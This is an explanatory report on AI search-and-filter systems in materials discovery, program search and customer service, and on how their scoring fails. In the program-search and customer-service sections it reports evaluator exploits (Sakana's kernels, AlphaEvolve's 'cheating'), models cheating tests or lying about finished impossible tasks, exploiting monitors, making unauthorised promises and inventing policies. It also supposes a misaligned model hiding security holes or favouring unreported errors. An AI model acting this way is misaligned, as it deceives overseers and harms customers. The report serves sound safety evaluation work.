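These figures come from the corrected version of the paper. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes over 17 days, about ten for each target it made. Only 30% of the recipes produced their target.

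Of the 17 targets it failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. The team later made two of these by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. In one case an ingredient evaporated, and in another the sample melted and did not crystallise. Three failures probably came from errors in the computed stability, which no change of recipe could fix. The last target was unstable even in the calculations, and more stable compounds formed instead.

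Among the 57 targets, computed stability showed no clear relation to success. All 57 had already passed the stability filter, so the filter may still have been useful. But for candidates on or very near the hull, the exact distance from it was little help in deciding which to try first.

### Identifying the product

X-rays scatter from a crystal at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the pattern can help identify the crystal. However, different crystals can produce almost the same pattern. This is a particular problem with *disorder*, where two elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. DFT calculations usually work with a small repeating unit in which every atom has a definite place. They may therefore predict a "new" crystal in which the two elements alternate in a regular order, when a furnace would produce the random version that chemists already know.

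The original A-Lab paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of them was new. They found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products they counted as claimed full successes (a slightly different group from the 36 in the table). In 24 cases there was no evidence for the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known. In 18 cases the predicted diffraction pattern fitted the measured one very badly. Three products were correctly identified but were already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD).

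Szymanski and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the new analysis. It confirmed 36 of the 40 successes still under consideration and was inconclusive for the other four. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

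In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues largely concede the point about novelty. The two groups still disagree over identification, partly because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues treat the missing order as an error. The 63% success rate is therefore a fair measure of how often the A-Lab produced roughly the composition and structure it was aiming for. It is far too high as a rate of discovering new materials, which Leeman and colleagues put at zero.

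The same problem affects GNoME's list. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, picked ten of its 384,870 entries at random and traced every one to a structure already in the ICSD, sometimes with different elements. Ten is a small sample, but they also found that the whole list differs from the ICSD in symmetry. The list's four most common symmetry types all lack a centre of symmetry and make up about a third of its entries. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1% of structures. Artificial ordering would produce this difference, because it lowers a crystal's symmetry.

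Many of these false novelties come from pairs of elements that behave almost identically, such as terbium and samarium. Cheetham and Seshadri suggest building that knowledge into the search. A rule that treats such elements as interchangeable would need little computation and could remove many known compounds before anyone tried to make them. *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) argues more generally for combining AI with chemical knowledge, because data are scarce and synthesis is complicated.

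A misaligned system that both ran the experiments and interpreted the results could misidentify products on purpose, and a weak identification step would make this easier. Nobody has suggested that the A-Lab's software did so. Leeman and colleagues could check the A-Lab's results because its developers had published graphs of the X-ray patterns, but had to reconstruct the data from the images. Publishing the raw data and keeping samples for other laboratories to measure would help catch both honest mistakes and deliberate misidentifications.

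### A useful property

A material can be stable, new and correctly identified but still useless. Cheetham and Seshadri counted more than 18,000 GNoME entries that contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in tiny amounts. About 23,500 more contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, the two groups make up about 11% of the list.

Microsoft's MatterGen, described by Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, starts with a random arrangement of atoms and refines it step by step towards a crystal with a requested property. For a laboratory test, the researchers requested four values of bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists being squeezed from all sides. They generated 8,192 candidates for each value, or 32,768 in total. Filters for novelty, stability and the presence of oxygen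 left 75. Experts chose four of these to make, and one synthesis succeeded.

Of the four candidates tried after all the earlier filters, one could be made, so the filters' combined precision was 25%. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 80%.

The successful candidate was TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. Its bulk modulus came out well below the predicted value.

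| | Bulk modulus (GPa) |
|---|---|
| Requested | 200 |
| Predicted by DFT | 222 |
| Highest of four measurements | 169 |
| Average of four measurements | 158 |

Zeni and colleagues report a result within 20% of the target. Their highest measurement is about 16% below the target and 24% below the DFT prediction, but their average measurement is 21% below the target. They prefer the highest because the sample was a powder and probably contained gaps, which would make it seem softer. This argument is reasonable, but the claim then depends on one measurement.

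The experimental bulk modulus values also depend partly on a calculation. The team measured Young's modulus, a different kind of stiffness, and converted it to bulk modulus using a computed value of 0.30 for Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material bulges sideways when compressed. If the true ratio were 0.25, the same measurement would give a bulk modulus of about 135 GPa instead of 169.

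In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) disputes that the team made a new material. The product has the same structure as a tantalum–chromium oxide that chemists first reported in 1971 and that was in MatterGen's data. The target had one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, while the known oxide has equal numbers of each. When Juelsholt refitted the published X-ray data, the ratio of tantalum to chromium was 43 to 57, which is closer to the known oxide than to the target. The original fit had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition.

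Juelsholt acknowledges that the new estimate could also be wrong, because the team did not describe the X-ray instrument. But the known oxide, with a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, is stiffer than the material MatterGen's search produced. The criticism doesn't apply to everything MatterGen proposes, since apart from some iron-based oxides, Juelsholt could not match any of its other published compounds to known ones.

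### How a weak early filter uses up laboratory time

When a filter lets through bad candidates, the next stage has to process them. GNoME needed about 17 DFT calculations for each stable crystal it found at a hit rate of 6%, and 1.25 at a hit rate of 80%. Seventeen calculations may be practical where seventeen attempts at synthesis would not be.

The A-Lab worked through its 57 targets at about 3.4 a day. If it had taken candidates straight from GNoME's neural network, without a DFT check, it would have had to try about 1,670 targets over around 500 days to reach 100 stable crystals at the network's early hit rate. At the final hit rate, it would have needed 125 targets and 37 days. Some of the 100 stable crystals would still fail to form. Even with the DFT check, trying all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals at this pace would take more than 300 years.

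However, a stricter early filter also rejects more good candidates. Merchant and colleagues deliberately kept candidates that the network placed up to 50 meV per atom above the hull, because the network's estimates were rough and DFT could then remove the unstable ones. The same threshold would be wasteful if the next stage were synthesis in a furnace. A filter should therefore be stricter when examining each candidate at the next stage takes more time or money.

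It also helps to use computationally demanding checks where errors are most likely. Aduru simulated a laboratory that could recalculate only 20% of GNoME's materials with r²SCAN. The laboratory found 40.4% of the disagreements by choosing the materials closest to the hull, and 45.8% by also considering chemical composition.

Expert time is the hardest requirement to reduce. Leeman and colleagues had to examine the A-Lab's products one by one, and Juelsholt's paper is mostly about a single compound. A laboratory that makes materials faster than people can identify them accumulates unverified claims.

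### When success is the danger

A failed attempt in these searches usually wastes some computing or a few grams of powder, but a successful one could still cause harm. The known example is drug-discovery software, which can also find highly toxic compounds. Someone looking for a poison can tolerate thousands of failures, just as a drug company can, and needs only one success. A better filter makes such a search more dangerous because it is more likely to pick out the compound that works. A safety case for a search-and-filter use therefore has to cover what the search is looking for and who can use the results, even if its failures are harmless. The A-Lab's developers, for instance, excluded mercury, arsenic and radioactive elements before the search began.

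## Program search scored by automatic tests

A computer can test a new program just by running it, while testing a new material takes a furnace and an X-ray machine. If the test gives a numerical score, a search can try thousands of programs and keep the best. Unlike a proof checker, which accepts or rejects each attempt on its own, a search for the fastest program compares attempts with one another, so a scoring error can decide which one it keeps.

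### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves programs step by step. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It picks earlier programs from a database, favouring those with good scores.
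2. It shows them to a language model, along with their scores, and asks for changes.
3. It runs the changed program through the evaluator, starting with easy tests so that bad programs drop out early.
4. It stores the new program and its score in the database, where later rounds can build on it.

AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of attempts, whereas DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch needed millions. AlphaEvolve could therefore use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single program.

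AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method that Strassen published in 1969. The new method also works on larger grids, by treating blocks of numbers as single entries. On a 1,024×1,024 grid, the saving repeats at five levels, which reduces the number of multiplications by about 10%. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%.

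Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. The checks on the winning programs varied.

| Task | Gain | Check on the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4×4 grids | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Rounding to exact values, to rule out numerical error |
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered | Recent workloads kept out of the search, then measurements in use |
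| Dividing up large multiplications when training Gemini | 23% faster on average | Half of the input sizes kept out of the search |
| A central step in running language models | 32% faster | Random inputs during the search, then experts confirmed the final code for all inputs |

The search for a job-assigning program could tolerate thousands of failures, but the program it selected now helps place jobs across all of Google's data centres, where it is used repeatedly. Novikov and colleagues limited the damage it could do. Google's existing software first works out which machines can run a job, and the new program only ranks them. A bad ranking would waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine that can't run it.

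Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists results from the following year, including a 30% cut in errors when detecting genetic variants. A newer DeepMind project adds proof checking to the search. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that improve algorithms for quantum computers. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports that the agents made some operations up to 290 times more efficient and used Lean to show that the algorithms were correct.

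General-purpose coding agents can now do similar work. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Berkeley benchmark that deletes the main contribution from the code of 48 published computer science papers, then gives an agent five hours to write something better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original researchers on 28 of the 48.

### The CUDA Engineer's false speedups

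In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used a similar search to write *kernels*, small programs that do calculations on Nvidia's chips. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups as high as 10 to 100 times over kernels in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

Outsiders who tested the kernels soon disagreed. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces the statement in which Sakana then acknowledged that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which had let kernels avoid the check for correct results in a number of cases. Sakana credited an outside reader with finding the problem. It also apologised, tightened the evaluation code and promised a revised paper, as All Global News'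 *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back* reported.

An exploit of this kind can be very simple. Suppose a test computes the right answer with trusted code, frees the memory that held it, and then runs the new kernel. If the kernel gets the same memory for its output and does nothing, the right answer is still there, so the test records a correct result and a running time close to zero.

The search kept whatever scored well, and a kernel that skipped the work scored very well, so the system could deceive without anyone designing it to. AlphaEvolve has had the same problem. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". In some cases a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the evaluator checked it only at certain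 points. A program could then score well with a function that was negative between those points.

The loop makes such mistakes worse, because a program that exploits the evaluator gets a high score and becomes a starting point for later programs. A good evaluator is also hard to write on the first try. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes many months of work to discover the hidden constraints that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, although Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem.

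### Why the top score is usually too high

Even without an exploit, the best score is probably due in part to luck. Suppose a program's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2.

With a perfect score, the best of 1,000 programs would on average be 3.24 standard deviations better than a typical one. With the noisy score, the top *score* averages √2 × 3.24 = 4.58. Quality and error have the same spread, so on average each contributes half of that:

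$$\text{expected true quality of the winner}=\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 3.24}{2}\approx 2.29.$$

| Programs tried | Best program, if the score were perfect | Winner's noisy score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

A bigger search still finds better programs here, but a search using the noisy score would need to try about 250,000 programs to do as well as one that tried 1,000 with a perfect score.

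If the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, a bigger search can find worse programs. Suppose one program in 1,000 exploits a bug that adds 10 to its score, regardless of its quality. A search of 100 programs rarely includes one of these, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.6. A search of 1,000 includes at least one 63% of the time, and one of them then nearly always wins, so the expected quality falls to about 1.0. If the errors have heavy tails and no upper limit, the winner of a large enough search will on average be no better than a program picked at random.

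A higher score always means higher expected quality if the scoring errors are normally distributed, but an extremely high score may be a reason for suspicion if the errors have heavy tails. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how a model in training at the AI company Poolside improved by 20% over a weekend on a software benchmark. Its score of about 64% would have put it ahead of much bigger models. The Poolside team suspected cheating because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped similarly. They found that the task files still contained each project's code history, which can reveal the solution.

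### Cheating when no honest solution exists

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed in 2024 that weak tests limit what resampling can achieve, but they mostly had ordinary bugs in mind. Later research has paid more attention to programs and agents that exploit the tests. For example, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of runs by agents built on three leading models, looking for cases where an agent raises a proxy score without improving on the real objective, or while doing worse on it.

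Giving an agent an impossible task is a direct way to look for cheating, because it can't pass the tests honestly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites figures from two developers. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. Because these figures measure different things, they can't be used to judge which model is more honest. They also don't reliably indicate how models behave on ordinary tasks, since models seem to behave worse as tasks get harder. Both companies have since released newer models, which may cheat more or less often.

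A search makes many attempts, so even a strict filter may not be enough. If a model tries to cheat in 45% of its attempts at an impossible task, and the tests catch 99% of the cheats, about four or five cheats will get through in 1,000 attempts. Everything that passes is wrong, because the task has no correct solution.

Developers could test their filters by including a few tasks they know to be impossible. Any solution that passes reveals a flaw in the tests. This should work well for a model that cheats whenever it is stuck, but less well for one that recognises the planted tasks and behaves honestly on them.

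### Harm that the tests do not measure

A program can pass every test without gaming any of them and still do harm. Many different programs can usually solve the same problem, and the tests don't determine which one the model picks. Suppose 1,000 versions of a program would pass, and ten of them have a security hole that no test covers. A model that picks a version at random would pick one with a hole 1% of the time. A misaligned model could pick one of the ten every time and get the same score.

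The difference is greater when a plan needs several flaws at once. If an attack requires a matching hole in each of three programs, random choices produce all three about one time in a million. A misaligned model that writes all three programs could produce them every time, even though each hole may look like an ordinary mistake.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute call this the *exploitable search problem*. They want an *unexploitable search*, which would still find high-scoring solutions but stop a model from using its freedom of choice for a hidden purpose.

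Making the model choose at random would help only if it randomised the right things, which is hard to arrange. A model could use different variable names in every program and still put the same security hole in each one. Choosing evenly among all the good solutions would avoid this, but for most problems nobody can compute such a choice.

The researchers instead propose training AI systems on a two-player game. Bob picks a test for some kind of bad solution, and Alice writes a solution without knowing which test he picked. If the test doesn't flag her solution, Alice wins. If it does, Bob wins only by writing an unflagged solution that scores about as well. If Alice favours particular solutions, Bob can learn to target them, so she does best by spreading her choices widely.

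With unlimited computing power and a simple pass-or-fail score, Alice would choose at random, with equal probability, among all the solutions that pass. If every harmful solution has a harmless counterpart that passes, at least half of her solutions will be harmless. This guarantee is weak by itself, because in the worst case a product with ten independently written parts would be entirely harmless only about once in 1,000 times.

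One critic argued that the game could make a good model worse. Bob could pick a test that flags *harmless* solutions, which would give a model that would otherwise always be harmless a reason to write harmful ones. The proposal's supporters replied that Bob would prefer more specific tests, and that a solution with many harmful features at once should look bad. The critic preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a capable person would write, but this requires people who can do the work. The game is still theoretical, and its inventors don't know how well it would work with realistic computing power.

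### Hidden tests and second opinions

The simplest defence against lucky scores is to retest the winner on cases that the search never used, as Google did for its job-assigning program. In the example with 1,000 programs, the winner's score would drop from 4.58 to about 2.29 on average, which is an unbiased estimate of its quality. A hidden test like this stays useful only while its results don't guide the search. If developers rerun the search until the winner does well on the hidden test, errors in that test also affect which program wins.

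Hidden tests also don't help if they share the flaw the program exploits. A kernel that gets its answer from leftover memory will pass any number of new cases if the same faulty code runs them.

A second evaluator can improve the choice of program. If two evaluators make independent errors of the same size, picking the program with the best average score raises the winner's expected quality from 2.29 to about 2.65. There is no gain if both evaluators always make the same errors.

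*Steering RL Training* tested monitors as second evaluators during a model's training. They reduced cheating even when they were not very accurate, but models trained with less accurate monitors tended to code worse. Penalising suspected cheating worked better than screening it out, but harmed coding more when the monitor was inaccurate. In some runs, the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor too.

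People can also read the winning program, which is much less work than reading all the attempts. This is easiest when the program is short, like the job-assigning program, whose formula is only a few lines long. But Georgiev and colleagues found that the search programs AlphaEvolve wrote were often difficult to interpret. This matters less in mathematics, because people can check the object the program found without understanding the program. When the program itself is the product, though, someone has to understand it well enough to notice what the tests missed.

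### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In software projects, *maintainers*, the people responsible for the code, decide whether to merge each proposed change. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes how four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for how strict they were with human work. Some rejections were about style, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

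METR made the adjustment because the maintainers' judgments were also imperfect. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had merged. Human contributors can normally respond to feedback, but the AI agents had no chance to do so. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, grades AI agents' code against maintainers' criteria for an acceptable change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Besides ordinary tests, the grading checks that a change touches only the code it needs to. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. An AI reviewer judges qualities such as readability.

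One task was to add a function that prints every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was the same, so the code would have passed a test of the output. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer's criteria required the whole message to be printed with the function.

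The task authors also tested their own grading. They wrote wrong or incomplete solutions to see whether any passed, and unusual but correct ones to see whether any failed. Developers could test the evaluator for a program search in the same way before starting the search.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more essential criteria. Many of these criteria test whether an agent does what a careful programmer would do without being told, such as fixing the same bug everywhere it occurs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. Each score also includes marks for quality, so the share of acceptable changes is at least as high as the score.

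This kind of grading leaves a model fewer passing solutions to choose from. For instance, a limit on which files a change may touch leaves fewer places to hide a security hole. But the grading can't rule out a hole that neither the maintainer nor the AI reviewer would recognise. While Cognition was checking the new tasks, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in one project's own version of the code.

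## Customer service agents

Customer service agents usually act without the kind of review that lets a software maintainer reject an AI agent's code before anyone uses it. When a customer service agent cancels a booking or promises a refund, that takes effect at once. This makes customer service a high-repetition use, although a company can often correct a mistake afterwards.

### How τ-bench tests an agent

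In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues give an agent a written company policy and a set of tools that read or change a database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only the return or the exchange, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The agent succeeds only if it returns the water bottle, makes no exchange, and tells the customer both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

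A program then compares the final database with the correct one and looks for the required information in the agent's messages. The result doesn't depend on how the conversation went, which is useful because the simulated customer words things differently each time. But an agent can break the policy and still pass, for example by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

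The original version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time in retail and 35% in airline. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same retail task was only about 25%.

Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, reports in its update *τ-knowledge* that leading models now routinely succeed more than 80% of the time on the airline and retail tasks and on a later telecom set. The paper *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder banking version, in which the agent has to search about 700 internal documents for the rules that apply. An average task draws on 18.6 of these documents and takes 9.5 tool calls.

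| Best banking score | One run | Four runs in a row |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (GPT-5.2) | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| May 2026 (GPT-5.5) | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| December 2026 (Qwen3.8 Max) | 51.3% | not reported |

The December score is from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, whose set-up may differ from Sierra's. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. When Sierra gave agents the documents they needed, the best score in March rose only to about 40%. Some models also did what the customer asked but then took an extra action, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement.

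If GPT-5.5's chance of success had been 37.4% on every banking task, it would have succeeded four times in a row only 2% of the time. It actually did so 20.6% of the time, which means it handled some tasks fairly dependably and nearly always failed others.

The benchmark itself has contained many mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark*, an online table of results from the same project, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights in violation of the policy. Some tasks asked for changes on dates that had already passed. An agent that followed the policy perfectly would have failed some of these tasks every time, and its operator might have concluded that it was unreliable.

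Sierra, where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, released corrected tasks in March 2026 after audits by Amazon and others, and added phone calls to the benchmark. With realistic noise and interruptions, voice agents completed 26–38% of tasks, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. A voice agent that misheard one letter of a name or email address could fail to identify the caller and be unable to continue.

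### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 airline tasks without known errors and 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ran each task five times, with adjustable randomness turned off where the model allowed it. They divide reliability into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What they tested | What they found |
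|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task gave the same result | Low for all models |
| Robustness | Reworded requests, failing tools and changed data formats | Most models coped with faults, but many stumbled on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matched its results | Better calibration, mixed progress on discrimination |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how badly | Fewer violations in recent models |

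*Outcome consistency*, the main consistency score, is lowest for tasks on which an agent succeeds about half the time. If an agent correctly approves a refund in three of five runs and wrongly denies it in the other two, the task scores only 0.04. An airline's inconsistent agent can give different answers to two passengers with the same claim, which is unfair and may expose the airline to legal claims.

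*Calibration* measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it should succeed in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* measures whether its confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. The discrimination score is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, so random confidence would score about 0.5. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports confidence close to 80% is well calibrated, but its confidence may not help identify the 20% of cases it got wrong.

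Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Outcome consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

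Consistency is useful in customer service only if the answers are also right. The consistency scores for 13 agents in Princeton's table are all multiples of 1/26, so they seem to show the share of the 26 airline tasks on which all five runs ended the same way. On that reading, the most accurate agent, at 83.1%, was consistent on 20 tasks, and an agent with 78.5% accuracy was consistent on 13. An agent with only 32.1% accuracy was consistent on 18, mostly by failing all five runs.

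Rabanser and colleagues don't think consistency is always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. An agent that always takes the same steps is easier to audit, but one that varies its approach may cope better with unexpected obstacles. They suggest that developers weight each dimension of reliability to suit the application, or leave it out. An airline would want its customer service agent to make the same refund decision whenever the facts are the same, but the wording could vary.

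The most common violations in the airline tests were wrong charges and refunds. Serious violations were rare. A second model looked for violations in the full record of each run, so some of the counts may be wrong.

### Promises the agent had no authority to make

Customer service agents also need to know which decisions somebody else has to make. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations, including customer service. The agent gets an inbox, a calendar, files and colleagues played by another AI model. The work is technically easy, but the agent has to find out whose approval it needs and what it may tell a customer. It passes only if it meets all of the task's checks.

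Each model tried each task three times. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, solved 84.0% of tasks at least once but only 50.0% all three times. In one task, a network broadcast displaced a local television show in which an advertiser had a slot. Astra updated the listings and told everyone who needed to know. But in two of the three runs it also offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those runs it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

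Across all the models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the checks that depended on other people. Within the second group, they passed 61.3% of the checks on discretion and fairness. They often failed by hinting at a secret they had declined to share.

The tests covered nine models at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, the models omitted required actions 30% less often but took forbidden actions only 10% less often. More reasoning seems to help an agent detect unfinished work more than it helps the agent detect decisions outside its authority. A company that pays for more reasoning may therefore get more complete service but nearly as many unauthorised promises.

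Barres and colleagues also had 54 professionals do the agent's job, sometimes with an AI assistant. On the 27 tasks where people and agents faced the same checks, the average agent was 26 percentage points ahead on technical checks and 21 points ahead on most checks involving other people. On discretion and fairness it was only one point ahead, which could easily be chance. The comparison favours the agents because the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock running eight times faster than real time, so it doesn't show that an agent would outperform an experienced employee.

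The 50.0% figure is probably too low for ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. But the AI judge was sometimes too lenient, which would make the scores too high.

### Two invented policies

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about a chatbot's wrong answer. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

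Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at $380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply for the reduced fare. Moffatt then bought two full-price tickets for a total of $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

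Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The decision also doesn't record whether other customers got the same answer. If the wrong answer came from a fixed script, every customer who asked would have got it. Repeated tests would then have shown perfect consistency, and only a comparison with the real policy would have revealed the error.

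In a later case, an AI support bot made up a company policy. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* records that in April 2025, users of the coding assistant Cursor were unexpectedly logged out. Fortune reported that a user who asked why got an email from the bot, "Sam", describing the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new policy. Cursor's cofounder Michael Truell replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy," according to eWeek. By then the story had spread among developers, and some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

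In each case, a customer acted on a bot's false statement and the company had to deal with the consequences. The bot didn't have to change anything in a database to do harm. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for made-up answers from their chatbots.

### Errors that a refund can undo

Suppose a company's agent handles 20,000 conversations a day and makes a mistake in 2% of them, or 400 a day. To average less than one a day, the company would need an error rate below one in 20,000.

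One counterargument is that most of these mistakes are easy to fix. A shop can refund a wrong charge, and an airline can move a passenger back to the right seat. On this view, a highly repetitive service can still tolerate occasional failure, because customers catch some of the mistakes and complain, which gives the agent or a human colleague a second try.

An experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggests how useful such complaints can be, although it tested desktop tasks, not customer service. The GPT-5 agent succeeded three times in a row on 45% of tasks. That share rose to 56% when the agent could retry up to five times after being told only that it had failed, and to 63% when a simulated user also explained what was wrong.

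How well a customer service operation tolerates mistakes depends on how many of them someone notices in time and how many of those the company can undo. For example, if customers or staff notice 70% of mistakes in time and the company can undo 90% of those, 63% of all mistakes get fixed and 37% remain unfixed.

| | Mistakes a day | Lasting mistakes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original service | 400 | 148 |
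| Error rate halved to 1% | 200 | 74 |
| 95% of mistakes noticed instead of 70% | 400 | 58 |
| Both changes | 200 | 29 |

In this example, noticing more mistakes helps more than halving the error rate. This supports the reply, so a safety case for customer service should include evidence about corrections as well as the agent's accuracy. A shop that mostly handles returns may reasonably accept an agent that makes mistakes every day.

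But customers report some errors more reliably than others. They will probably complain about a refund that is too small but may keep quiet about one that is too large. A customer who doesn't know the policy may also accept a wrong refusal, as Moffatt might have done without a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

Some mistakes can't be fully remedied. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Damages covered the difference in fare but couldn't restore the choice of whether to travel. Similarly, if an agent reveals a customer's address to a stranger, no correction can undo the disclosure. Corrections also take time and effort. Moffatt had to take the airline to a tribunal, and got an order for payment 15 months after asking the chatbot.

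The same small mistake can also affect many customers before anyone fixes it. Air Canada admitted the problem 89 days after Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot. If five customers a day had relied on the same wrong answer for three months, paying each of the 450 what Moffatt received in damages would have cost about $293,000. A company that counts only the cost of a single refund will miss this risk, because the same error can lead to many refunds.

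The reply is weakest against deliberate misbehaviour, because a misaligned agent could favour errors that nobody would report, such as paying a refund to an accomplice. Dishonest customers can similarly exploit an honest agent by finding wording that gets an undeserved refund and reusing it. In both cases, the company may lose the money before it knows anything is wrong.

### Limits, handovers and audits

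Limits on an agent's actions reduce the harm a single mistake can do. In τ-bench, the software enforces some rules. For example, it returns an error if an agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules, such as how many bags a passenger may check for free, exist only in the written policy, so an agent that misreads it can still enter the wrong number.

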